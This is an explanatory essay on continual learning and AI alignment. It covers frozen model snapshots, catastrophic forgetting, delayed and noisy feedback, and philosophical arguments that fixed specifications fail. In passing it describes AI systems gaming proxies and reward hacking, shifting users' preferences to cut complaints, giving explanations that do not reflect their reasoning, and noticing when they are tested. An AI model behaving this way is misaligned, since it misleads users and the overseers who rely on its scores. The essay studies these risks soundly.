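# Continual learning and self-correcting AI alignment

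## Frozen models and models that keep learning

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend and would endorse. Continual learning is lasting change in a system while people are using it, ideally without losing earlier abilities. It matters for alignment because most large AI models learn nothing lasting after release. If training has left such a model with a bad disposition, the model will not correct it in response to the harm it causes. Somebody has to notice the harm and retrain the model. Researchers disagree about how serious a limitation this is, and some think it is closer to a safeguard.

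### From training to release

A large language model is a neural network, which is to say a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input text into an output text. The weights start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and have it predict what comes next. A quantity called the loss measures how far off the predictions are, and the training algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single weight w, the simplest version of the rule is:

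new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss at old w)

Here η is the step size, which sets how far one round of training can move the weight.

After pretraining, a network can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers make it a better one in a second stage, post-training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning: they score the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes post-training as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, to write code and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers therefore do much of the work of shaping a model's values in this stage. "Values" here means the lasting dispositions by which a model ranks outcomes and chooses actions, and implies nothing about inner experience. The line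 between the stages is not sharp, though. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model released in September 2026, OpenAI reported alignment improvements ranging from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

Then the developer stops adjusting the weights, tests the result and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Its developers train it on code up to a cutoff date, fix its weights, check among other things that it refuses to write malware, and release it. After people have used it for months, the developers collect feedback, then train, test and release a second version. CodeBot's weights do not change between the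 two releases, so the public gets the same model that the testers examined. This would no longer be true if CodeBot kept learning after deployment.

A frozen model's behaviour can still change. The model adapts within a conversation because everything the user has typed so far is part of its input. This in-context learning is lost when the conversation ends unless something saves it. The software around the weights can change too. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company sometimes updates the systems that route requests, screen for unsafe content and pick each word from the model's predictions, and these updates can produce minor differences in behaviour while the weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a larger change. On September 25, 2026, the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how two of its models understood images, and advised customers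 who relied on image inputs to rerun their tests. The models kept their names. The developer can also replace a frozen model with a new one.

### What counts as continual learning

Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant that a function it keeps using no longer exists. The correction could be stored in any of five places.

- The context, meaning the text the model is working from at the moment. The assistant avoids the function until the session ends. Sessions can be long: Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a limit of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its latest models.
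- A memory store, such as a file of notes or a database. The system writes the correction down and reads it back into the context next time.
- The surrounding software, often called a scaffold, which decides when to call the model and what to do with its output. It could gain a step that checks every function against the current documentation.
- The tools the model can call. A search tool for the documentation would let the assistant look the function up.
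- The weights. Further training makes the model less likely to propose the function in the first place, with no reminder in its input.

All but the first persist by default, and the first can persist if the session never closes or a summary carries over into the next one.

Some writers reserve the term "continual learning" for the last item. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does so explicitly, for a safety reason. Someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove harmful patterns from the weights. Chan is less strict in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, but calls in-context learning, document retrieval and text-based memory "hacks". She objects that most of these fixes are single steps that do not build on one another, and that stored text is a poor mechanism compared with the brain's memory. Other researchers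 count any persistent update during deployment and treat continual learning as a matter of degree, so for them a coding assistant with a file of project notes is already a weak continual learner.

Some designs freeze only part of the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes a Google Research design called Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens while the main network stays frozen. The module is a memory store that works by updating weights, and the strict definition of continual learning does not specify how much of a network has to change to qualify.

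The wider definition is the better starting point for questions about alignment. Correction depends on whether a bad outcome has a lasting effect on later choices, and a note in a memory file can have that effect. A note may well affect behavior less deeply than a change in the weights, but that is an empirical question that the definition should leave open.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

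Unlike adding notes to a file, updating a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or dispositions when a network trains on something new. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied a case at the engineering company Bosch, where models that predict maintenance needs had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. Earlier configurations stayed in operation as new ones arrived, so a model that mastered the newest but got worse on the rest was not much help. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining on it repeatedly is often infeasible in such factories because the machines generate too much of it.

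A model with one weight shows how training on new data can overwrite what a model learned earlier. The model predicts the wear on a machine as w times a sensor reading. The true wear is 2 times the reading on machine A and 5 times the reading on machine B. Training on A brings w to 2. Training on B alone then brings w to 5, so for a reading of 10 from machine A, the model now predicts 50 instead of 20. The updates don't preserve the correct prediction for A because A's data no longer contributes to the loss.

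If the model also has a second weight that applies only to readings from B, training on B raises both weights by the same amount. This takes w from 2 to 3.5 and the new weight from 0 to 1.5. They add up to 5, so the model gets B right. For A's reading of 10 it now predicts 35, which is off by 15 instead of 30, so the extra capacity has halved the forgetting.

Sources disagree on whether the same relief carries over to real models. Chan considers forgetting less of an issue now, partly because large models have more capacity, so new learning interferes less with old. But Transformer reported a worry that larger language models might forget more.

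If the step size η in the update rule is close to zero, the model keeps what it knew about machine A but learns machine B very slowly. With a larger η, it learns B quickly but forgets A just as quickly. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma, where plasticity is the capacity to learn. Every continual learning method has to balance stability and plasticity, and the right balance for facts about software libraries may differ from the right one for a disposition to tell the truth.

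A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that after long training it gradually becomes unable to learn anything new, even with the step size unchanged. This can happen when the slopes in the update rule shrink towards zero, so the model keeps making errors but they no longer change its weights. Forgetting could erase a good disposition that post-training had put in place, because later training can update the weights that hold it like any others. Loss of plasticity could instead preserve a bad disposition, however much evidence of harm the model receives.

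### How leading models change in late 2026

Developers' own documents describe replacing models with new versions rather than letting released models keep learning. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights of an existing model ID, the name by which a programmer calls a model. An improved version gets a new ID. Anthropic's current models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, are all fixed snapshots. OpenAI works in much the same way. It explains on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that snapshots let customers lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) for that model, so customers cannot adjust its weights either.

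Developers can replace models quickly. OpenAI released five general-purpose models to programmers between September 3 and October 26, 2026. It also maintains a pointer called "chat-latest", which leads to whatever model ChatGPT is currently running, and moved that pointer to a new snapshot in June, August and October. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may therefore feel that the model is changing. It changes because OpenAI replaces it with another model, since the conversation itself does not alter the weights.

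A new version of a model does not have to be built from the old one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, describes the model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model. In such cases, the developer has to train the desired values again from scratch, and can pass on what it learned from the previous model's mistakes only through data, grading and tests.

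Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is the closest a commercial product comes to learning from use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe its training cycle, which takes about five hours, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' responses into reward signals. It then updates all the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. In a comparison on live users, the method produced small gains, raising the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cutting dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Each version is still frozen while it serves users, so Cursor has sped up the cycle of training, freezing, testing and release without removing any of the steps.

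Research models go further. In the November 2026 paper *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Jiajun Fan and colleagues built a language model with 27 billion weights that can adjust its own weights. They tested it by having it repair a broken version of itself. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, thinks the paper could come to be seen as a major turning point. Repairing a planted fault is still some way from learning from everyday use, and no leading developer has documented a flagship model that changes its weights directly from what users do. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of closed models, so the public has to rely on what the companies write about whether their models do this.

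Most of the interest in continual learning is practical and has little to do with values. People want an assistant that keeps up with new software libraries and stops repeating mistakes they have corrected many times. Transformer reported that informed people disagreed widely about the prospects at the start of 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved in the next few years, whereas the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. With the year almost over, Anthropic's and OpenAI's release practices give no sign that the companies have begun updating their flagship models' weights through use, though memory stores and long contexts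 may have met some of the demand.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The argument about alignment also starts from the fact that the consequences of a frozen model's actions do not change its weights. The strong form of the argument is that no alignment can correct itself without continual learning. The weak form is that continual learning would make correction faster or better than it is now.

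Whether the strong form holds depends largely on what "itself" refers to. If it refers to the model alone, the strong form is close to true by definition, at least for values stored in the weights, because a frozen model cannot change them. If it refers to the model together with the people who retrain it, the strong form is a factual claim, and new versions every few weeks are evidence against it to the extent that they fix what went wrong in the old ones. The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false, but faster updates help only if they move the values in the right direction and leave the good ones intact.

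People take four positions on these claims. Some hold that alignment needs learning after deployment, while others hold that retraining by developers is already enough. A third group argues that learning after deployment would make alignment harder, and a fourth that correction of any kind comes too late for the worst errors.

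## What a feedback loop from consequences to values needs

All four positions assume something about how an error turns into a lasting correction. Suppose an assistant that answers health questions has learned to reassure people because reassuring answers scored well in training. It tells a user that a worrying symptom is probably nothing, and three weeks later the user is in hospital. For that harm to correct the habit, someone or something has to observe the outcome, judge that it was bad, trace it to the assistant's behaviour, change the disposition behind that behaviour, keep the change, and check that nothing else broke. A frozen model can be part of such a loop if its developers carry out the remaining steps.

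Engineers call this feedback control. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), an essay about recursive self-improvement (AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves), compares alignment to spaceflight. A rocket aimed at Mars by launch angle alone would miss by millions of kilometres, because small disturbances grow. Spacecraft measure how far they are off course and correct with thrusters, so the launch only has to be roughly right. The hope is that initial training would also only have to be roughly right. A navigator knows where Mars is, but the essay leaves open how to define the target for a model's values and how to measure the distance from it.

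### The six components

Developers don't see many of the consequences of a model's answers. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that the servers that train a model usually cannot reach the environments in which people use it. Coding is a favourable case. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's users react within an hour of a suggested edit, though they expect the wait to grow to several hours as the model takes on longer tasks. A less favourable case, from Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi's *Position* (2026), is a robot vacuum cleaner, which gets thorough feedback in an instrumented factory but only sporadic feedback in a home. The health assistant may get even less, since a user in hospital may never open the app again. If nobody observes the harm, the model will keep the habit that caused it, however well it can learn.

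After an outcome is observed, something still has to judge whether it was good. The agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026) gets a single bit after each task, which records whether the final state of a database matches the right answer. Advice can rarely be checked this way, so developers ask people for ratings, and people tend to give them too early. *RLHS* (2025) found that ratings collected at the end of a consultation often misrepresented how useful it had been, and that training on them moved models away from what users needed. Its remedy is to show raters a simulation of what happens next before they rate. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting feedback over a longer period instead. Either approach would help with the health assistant, whose reassurance feels good at the time.

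In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how much a model's learning depends on how its attempts are judged. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated shop, and each night training adjusted a small set of added weights using the attempts a judge had accepted. When the true outcome served as judge, the model's exam score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 by day 7 and fell back to 27 by day 14. The self-judging model also got second attempts at tasks it judged it had failed, so the comparison does not completely isolate the judge's effect, but the rest of the nightly loop was the same.

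Kongsilp also ran the loop at a simulated customer-service desk, where a separate model judged each attempt by the customer's reaction. The model read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The customers could not see the company's database, so they thanked the agent for work it had not done, and a model that was better at reading reactions would not have helped.

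Tracing a bad outcome to its cause is hard, even when the verdict on the outcome is correct. The health assistant may have reassured the user because it lacked a medical fact, misread the question, or prefers pleasing people to warning them. Only the last is a fault in its values, and each needs a different fix. Researchers call the general problem credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, treats it as the core bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models, one that gets worse as agents' runs get longer.

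Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a run with hundreds of tool calls, one of them to a tool that does not exist. That one mistake barely affects the final reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning hardly discourages it. Cursor's remedy is to insert a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, and train the model, for that step only, towards the predictions it makes with the hint. This works well for a call to a nonexistent tool, but someone must already know which step was wrong and what a better one would look like. When a disposition is spread thinly over thousands of friendly answers, working that out is most of the problem.

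The system also has to work out how widely a correction applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a single reply from a user may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for any lasting change. The complaint about the missed symptom could mean "be more careful with this symptom", "be more careful with this user" or "stop reassuring people without grounds". If the system reads the complaint too narrowly, it will keep the habit in other situations, but if it reads it too broadly, it may stop answering health questions.

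Even a well-aimed update can change something shallower than the disposition. Kongsilp's shopping model, for example, improved almost entirely by learning to finish a purchase. It bought something on 19% of the exam tasks before training, and on 99% after 14 days of training scored by the true outcome. Its exam score more than quadrupled, but it got no better at choosing products, and the average quality of what it bought went from 67 to 63 out of 100. Similarly, the health assistant could learn to end every answer with "see a doctor if you are worried" while still reassuring people in the rest of the answer.

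The change then has to outlast the conversation that prompted it. The agent in *Learning on the Job* stores what it learns in a memory outside its frozen weights. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* describes training the accumulated knowledge into the weights, so the model no longer needs notes. Knowledge trained into the weights can still fade. Four of Kongsilp's runs learned from a strict judge that let few failures through but accepted only about two lessons a day. Their scores fell from between 53 and 60 on day 14 to between 9 and 22 on day 60, for unknown reasons.

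A popular model also runs as many copies, so a lesson that only one copy learns protects few users. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a model is safe to deploy. The argument relies on training throughout deployment to keep the error rate from drifting upwards. It holds only if the updates are frequent enough and reach every copy, and only where a few errors cannot do great harm.

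Finally, a correction that succeeds on some tasks can make a model worse at others. At Kongsilp's service desk, the larger of two models trained for 30 days on only true successes. About three quarters of these came from airline tasks, the easiest for it. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which it never trained on, fell from 32% to 10%. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three runs, but a developer who looked only at the airline score would have missed the drop.

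Developers have to check a changing model repeatedly, as Cursor does with each version of Composer. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that learns from its own matches between drivers and riders. Lyft measured the system's effect by alternating between the old and new policies. Behdin and colleagues quote its engineers as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". They recommend keeping a fallback policy ready in case the learning system goes wrong.

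Continual learning directly supplies two of these components, changing the disposition and keeping the change, but only if the updates go deep enough and last. It makes observations from real use more valuable but does not produce them. Judging and tracing need separate mechanisms, and checking becomes more work. Behdin and colleagues, who argue strongly for learning after deployment, limit their case to what they call measurable deployment, where a system keeps receiving a trustworthy score after release, such as completed rides or accepted code suggestions. It is hard to name a comparable score for an assistant's honesty.

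They accept that periodic retraining is also a way of learning, but object that people usually decide when and how to do it, which limits the updates to what people know. Relying on people this way is probably a drawback for a ride-matching system, but it may be the reason to prefer retraining for values, since people are still the best judges available for several of the components.

### Delay and noise in an invented example

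Suppose the health assistant holds 10,000 conversations a day and gives harmful advice in 2% of them, or 200 a day. Complaints arrive 21 days after the conversation. Suppose also, generously, that the first update to use the complaints removes the fault completely. (All of these numbers are invented.)

If the developer releases a new version every 90 days and the first complaints just miss a release, the fault lasts for 21 + 90 = 111 days and causes 22,200 harmful conversations. With nightly updates, it lasts for 22 days and causes 4,400. This large improvement supports the weak claim that continual learning would make correction faster. The average gap is smaller than in this worst case, because a fault whose complaints arrive at a random point in the release cycle waits about 45 days for the next version and causes 13,200 harmful conversations.

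Of the 4,400 harmful conversations that remain with nightly updates, 4,200 come from the delay in the signal. Updating hourly instead of nightly could prevent at most another 200, while learning about the harm after 7 days instead of 21 would prevent 2,800. So once updates are nightly, the developer can prevent far more harm by detecting it sooner than by updating more often.

The complaints are also noisy. Suppose that 5% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones lead to a complaint. Over 21 days that gives:

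- harmful: 4,200 × 5% = 210 complaints
- harmless: 205,800 × 1% = 2,058 complaints

Only 210 of about 2,270 complaints, or 9%, concern harmful advice, so a system that trusts every complaint learns mostly from noise. The absence of a complaint is even less informative. Because 95% of harmful conversations draw no complaint, 1.9% of the conversations without one contain harmful advice, compared with 2% of all conversations.

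The developer could have someone review the complaints. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would accept 189 of the true complaints and about 206 of the false ones, so slightly more than half of the lessons would still be wrong. At 99% accuracy, about 91% of the lessons would be right. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces many false lessons.

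This also makes the 22-day figure look optimistic. The first nightly update would use complaints about only one day's conversations, 10 of them true and 98 false. Waiting for the complaints about 21 days of conversations would provide 210 true ones, but it would take another 20 days, during which another 4,000 harmful conversations would take place.

Delay causes a further problem for a system that updates often. After the first update has fixed the fault, complaints about the old version keep coming in for another 21 nights. Put the assistant's caution on a scale, and say that it starts 10 points too low. Each night the system corrects by some fraction k of the error that the complaints reveal:

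new error = current error − k × (error 21 days ago)

With k = 1, the first update brings the assistant to the right level. The next 21 updates still respond to the old version, and each adds another 10 points, so the assistant ends up 210 points too cautious. In this simple model, the errors die out only if k is below about 0.07. More generally, according to the essay on feedback control, long delays can make a controllable system uncontrollable.

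Jackson and colleagues have a related worry about a real system, Composer. They try to train it only on data from the current version or one very close to it, because older data, they write, would increase the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. This is feasible when feedback arrives after an hour and a new version comes out every five hours. If feedback took 21 days, the developer could record which version each complaint concerns and discard the outdated ones, or could pause after each update until complaints about the new version arrive. Either way, the developer would have to wait three weeks for evidence about whether one correction worked before making the next, and nightly updating would lose much of its advantage.

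### Three depths of change

Corrections also differ in how deep they go, and the shallowest happen within a session. If a user mentions that she has heart disease, the assistant answers her more carefully from then on, but it returns to its habit of reassurance with the next user. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) puts in-context learning on the lowest of three levels. Periodic retraining is on the same level, even though it changes the weights, because Spizzirri sees the system as still working towards a fixed standard between retrainings.

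On the second level, the weights change during deployment but still move towards a fixed target, as in nightly training to reduce complaints. Such training can change a model's values, and may well improve them if the target is good. It can also leave them unchanged. For example, the assistant might learn which symptoms tend to produce complaints, become careful about those, and reassure people about everything else. If the target itself is flawed, nothing in the training will reveal it. An assistant gets few complaints when users never notice the harm its bad advice does, so it scores well on this target.

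The third level is revising the standard. Someone might realise that the number of complaints is a poor stand-in for users' health and replace it with something better. Spizzirri goes further and wants a system whose values form through continuing interaction with people, and which can revise the concepts it uses to understand those values. Such a system would need contact with people who respond morally, feedback from real consequences, a part in moral discussion, and the ability to adopt new moral categories without outside retraining.

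Spizzirri makes the difference testable by separating four things that can be closed to revision: the weights, the objective, human oversight, and the concepts through which a system interprets values. A system counts as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its weights change constantly. By that test, Composer would probably still be closed, because its engineers are the ones who revise the reward, even though its weights change every few hours.

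The health assistant does not need the third level. Everyone concerned already agrees that false reassurance is bad, but the training signal captured this poorly, and engineers can write a better one. Spizzirri describes such repairs as replacing one snapshot of human values with a newer one and argues that they are not enough for highly autonomous systems, but they are enough for many ordinary faults.

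The case for revising a standard itself is stronger when its terms no longer fit the situation. In one of Spizzirri's examples, an assistant must get users' consent before it takes important actions, but over time users come to trust it so much that they approve whatever it proposes. The original rule doesn't settle whether that approval still amounts to consent, and more training towards the same rule would only make the assistant better at getting approval. The model doesn't necessarily have to revise the rule itself, since developers could notice the problem and rewrite it. But someone has to be able to, and a loop that only adjusts weights includes no way to do so.

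### Aims that change over a system's lifetime

If a system's aims develop while it operates, choosing the right aims before release is not enough. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* argues that there is a substantial probability artificial general intelligence would have such aims. Its designer would then need to find what the paper calls a meta-function, a rule that guides the developing aims to an equilibrium at which the system behaves in line with human values.

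A toy example shows the appeal of such a loop. Suppose a number from 0 to 100 represents how much weight a system gives to caution, and each round of feedback moves it halfway towards 60. After five rounds, a system that starts at 0 reaches about 58, and one that starts at 100 reaches about 61. By then the starting point hardly matters, much as thrusters make a spacecraft's initial aim matter less. But if the feedback pushes towards 80 because people overreact to rare accidents, both systems end up near 80. The designer no longer has to get the initial aims exactly right, but does have to get the process right, including the feedback that determines where the system settles.

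That feedback comes from people, whose own preferences change. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment is best defined as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. Developers choose some of the changes. Behdin and colleagues list new regulations and shifting priorities among the reasons a deployed system's goals may need to change. A system has to be able to follow such changes without treating every new demand as legitimate.

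The harder case is a system that changes the people who judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing what its users want, in ways they may not welcome. In the toy version, the system would change the 60. The health assistant could reduce complaints by warning people when they need it or by gradually teaching them to expect nothing better than reassurance, and a loop that counts complaints rewards both in the same way.

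A developer can measure this kind of drift against a fixed standard. If the standard may change too, the developer needs a way to tell good revisions from bad ones. Spizzirri acknowledges that an open process could settle on the wrong goals or be manipulated, and argues that people could observe and manage it much as they do the moral development of children. That comparison is less reassuring for a system that can tell when it is being tested. Spizzirri also counts as unresolved the problem that the people monitoring the process need criteria of their own. If those criteria are fixed, the loop still depends on a fixed standard, and if they develop together with the system, they may drift along with it.

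## The case that alignment needs learning after deployment

The best-known argument for letting deployed systems learn is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Silver and Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers whose main interest is capability. They argue that AI developers are running out of human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that the next generation of agents will have to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Such an agent would pursue a goal for months or years in one continuous stream of experience. Silver and Sutton discuss safety in only a few paragraphs near the end, but they make a clear case that a system that keeps learning could be safer than one that has stopped.

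### A reward that users can correct

A frozen model can be poorly suited to a world that has changed since its training. Hardware may fail, a pandemic may change how people live, or a discovery may lead to many new technologies. An agent that keeps learning could observe such changes and adjust. Silver and Sutton think it may be even more important that such an agent could recognise when its behaviour distresses people, and stop. A frozen model can also do this during a conversation, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless the lesson is saved elsewhere.

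They also want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an answer, rather than from ratings people give before they know those consequences. If an agent writes a cake recipe, for example, the reward would come from someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, not from someone who has only read the recipe.

No single measurement can capture everything a user might want from a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme with two levels. On the lower level, a neural network combines measured signals into one reward, which the agent learns to maximize. The signals could be heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. On the upper level, the user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are, adjusts the network that computes the reward. Because the agent learns mostly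 from the measured signals, a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of learning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fitness reward is

reward = thousands of steps + s × hours of sleep

and that s starts at 1. A plan that gives the user 14,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep a day earns 20. A gentler plan with 9,000 steps and 8 hours earns 17, so the agent learns to push the first. The user complains that she is exhausted, and her feedback raises s to 3. The plans now earn 32 and 33, and the agent switches to the gentler one. Nobody had to know the right balance between steps and sleep in advance.

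Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that turns all the Earth's resources into paperclips. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward before the machine did this. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits a loophole. They add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes that their approach would keep such an agent safe.

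The scheme can only correct errors that the feedback reveals. A user who is delighted with her step count and blames her tiredness on work will never raise s. The essay concedes in a footnote that the user's feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective, with everything on the lower level serving it. On that reading, the target is still fixed, but at a higher level. This is probably progress, because satisfaction is closer than a step count to what people care about, but an agent can also raise satisfaction in bad ways.

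*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already attributed reward hacking to training against a frozen reward model, and recommended learning the reward model online from user feedback instead. This argument requires continued learning only in the model of what users want. A developer could keep that model up to date and still release the assistant itself as a series of frozen snapshots, much as Cursor does with Composer.

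The essay's last safety argument is that experience takes time. A new drug needs real trials, however good the AI that designed it, and this may naturally limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The limit is weak where systems can gain experience quickly. AlphaProof, the mathematics system that Silver and Sutton use as an early example of their new era, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

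They concede that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to step in, so it needs to earn more trust. One that has moved away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret.

### Why a fixed specification fails, according to Spizzirri

Spizzirri reaches a more radical conclusion from philosophy. In *The Specification Trap* (December 2025, revised April 2026), he argues that no method that turns human values into a formal object, such as a reward function or a list of principles, and then trains a system towards it can produce robust alignment by itself. By "robust" he means that the system keeps the same commitments when it gains new abilities, meets situations unlike its training, or gets access to tools and resources.

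His first premise, taken from David Hume, is that facts alone never settle what ought to be done. A rater who chooses answer A over answer B may be expressing a deep conviction or a passing whim, following the crowd, misreading the question, or trying to influence the AI, and the record is the same in every case. Collecting more records would not tell the developer what people should have chosen, because records show only what they did choose.

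A developer might reply that she can assume a standard, for instance that false reassurance is bad, and use the data to apply it. Spizzirri answers that this moves the gap into the assumption. He is right, but the same holds for anyone who acts on a moral view. The premise therefore shows that developers need moral judgement as well as data, not that their judgement is bad.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy conflict and have no common measure. A system that moderates online content, for example, has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks them all, but if Berlin was right, no complete ranking exists. Engineers can avoid ranking everything by keeping a set of options, none of which beats another in every respect. But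 the system still has to pick one when it acts, and for that it needs weights, an arbitrary choice, or a person to decide each case.

The third premise is that deployment changes what words for values mean. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem, after an old puzzle about how a reasoning system can work out what an action changes and what it doesn't. During training, for example, "transparency" means giving clear explanations. Later the system learns to produce clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer, so the word covers both explanations that reflect its reasoning and explanations that don't. Raters cannot reliably tell them apart, so collecting more ratings would not fix the training target.

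Each problem has partial workarounds, but Spizzirri argues that the workarounds depend on solving the other problems, and this circularity is the "trap" in the paper's title. Learning values from choices works only if the choices converge, and conflicting values prevent that. Weighting the values could settle the conflicts, but facts about choices cannot justify the weights. Storing either solution requires stable concepts.

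The circle rules out a complete and permanent specification, but it does not show how large the resulting errors will be. Spizzirri therefore limits his claim, saying that the trap becomes dangerous for autonomous systems but that tools need only a correct specification, monitoring and containment. He treats the difference between tools and autonomous systems as one of kind, but it is hard to say which a coding agent that works alone for several days would be.

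### Where the failure starts

In the revised paper, Spizzirri traces the fault to "closure", the moment when a specification stops changing and becomes a target for optimisation. Until then, people can still notice that it has missed something, but afterwards training finds answers that score well without serving the values behind the specification. The search for high scores also takes the system into situations that nobody considered when writing the specification, so it becomes a worse guide to those values as the system gets better at optimising for it.

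This is why ordinary continual learning does not satisfy him. In a version dated February 2026, he dismissed it for turning "a static trap into a moving trap". In the April revision, he calls it the right direction but keeps his objections. He argues that new data about people's choices is no better than old data at settling what they ought to choose, that each update still forces conflicting values into one representation, and that the system's concepts stay fixed after training. He counts Titans, the Google design with a self-updating memory, as real progress on the problem of frozen weights, but its objective stays fixed. Only the deepest of his three depths of change, at which the standard itself can be revised, would count as an escape from the trap.

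It would be a partial escape at best. Spizzirri accepts that nothing can close Hume's gap, and describes an open system as living with conflicting values as people do. So two of his three premises apply to a system whether or not it keeps learning. Only the third, about changing concepts, clearly favours learning. He also says the strongest objection to his paper is that "open specification" may be a placeholder for a solution, and admits that the objection has force.

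He says a closed system would refute his thesis if it stayed robustly aligned as its abilities and autonomy grew and its circumstances changed, so the thesis is testable in principle. But the absence of such a demonstration would only weakly support open systems, which would have to pass the same test.

### What the impossibility results rule out

A companion paper formalizes part of this argument. Spizzirri describes its main result as a guarantee-impossibility theorem about systems that are trained towards a single numerical reward and then frozen. The theorem assumes that the proxy people use to monitor a system may not identify what they value. If several sets of values would produce the same scores, good scores cannot guarantee that the system has the right one. According to his summary, adaptation within a conversation does not help, because it does not change what training made the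 system robustly pursue.

Suppose one health assistant warns users whenever a symptom is serious, and another warns them whenever they seem likely to complain. If every seriously ill user in the tests also seems likely to complain, the two assistants get identical scores. They behave differently only when a seriously ill user seems unlikely to complain, and such a case arises only after the developer has released one of them.

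*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, however small the mismatch allowed between a proxy and human values, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic to optimise. The paper also points out that not all proxies are catastrophic, and that the one constructed in its proof is not particularly natural. The result therefore shows that a small mismatch does not guarantee safety, but it does not establish how likely a developer's own proxy is to be catastrophic.

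Stronger assumptions can also restore guarantees. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats each imperfect measure of a goal as one member of a larger family, and analyzes how many of them a system must learn from before it does well on the rest. That number depends on how the measures a developer has relate to the ones she lacks. In the health example, she would need some reason to believe that the tests include enough ill users who don't complain. Learning after deployment could provide new measures, but it would not by itself give her that reason.

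Letting a model keep learning after deployment does not avoid the problem of verifying its alignment. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) argues that testing a model's behaviour before an update cannot guarantee its alignment afterwards. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) holds that certifying alignment across open-ended deployment is infeasible in general, though restricted cases may be manageable. Its argument applies to both frozen and learning models. If the lack of a guarantee is an objection to frozen models, it is also an objection to learning models, which would need to be verified again after every update.

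### Softmax and alignment that is never finished

Spizzirri suspects that values cannot form without other agents, and that a system that learned them from a single supervisor would get an impoverished version. The AI company Softmax has built its research programme on a similar idea. Its founder, Emmett Shear, was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. In Protocolized's *Bridge Atlas Episode 4*, he recalls that his time there left him asking what it means to align a model, and to what.

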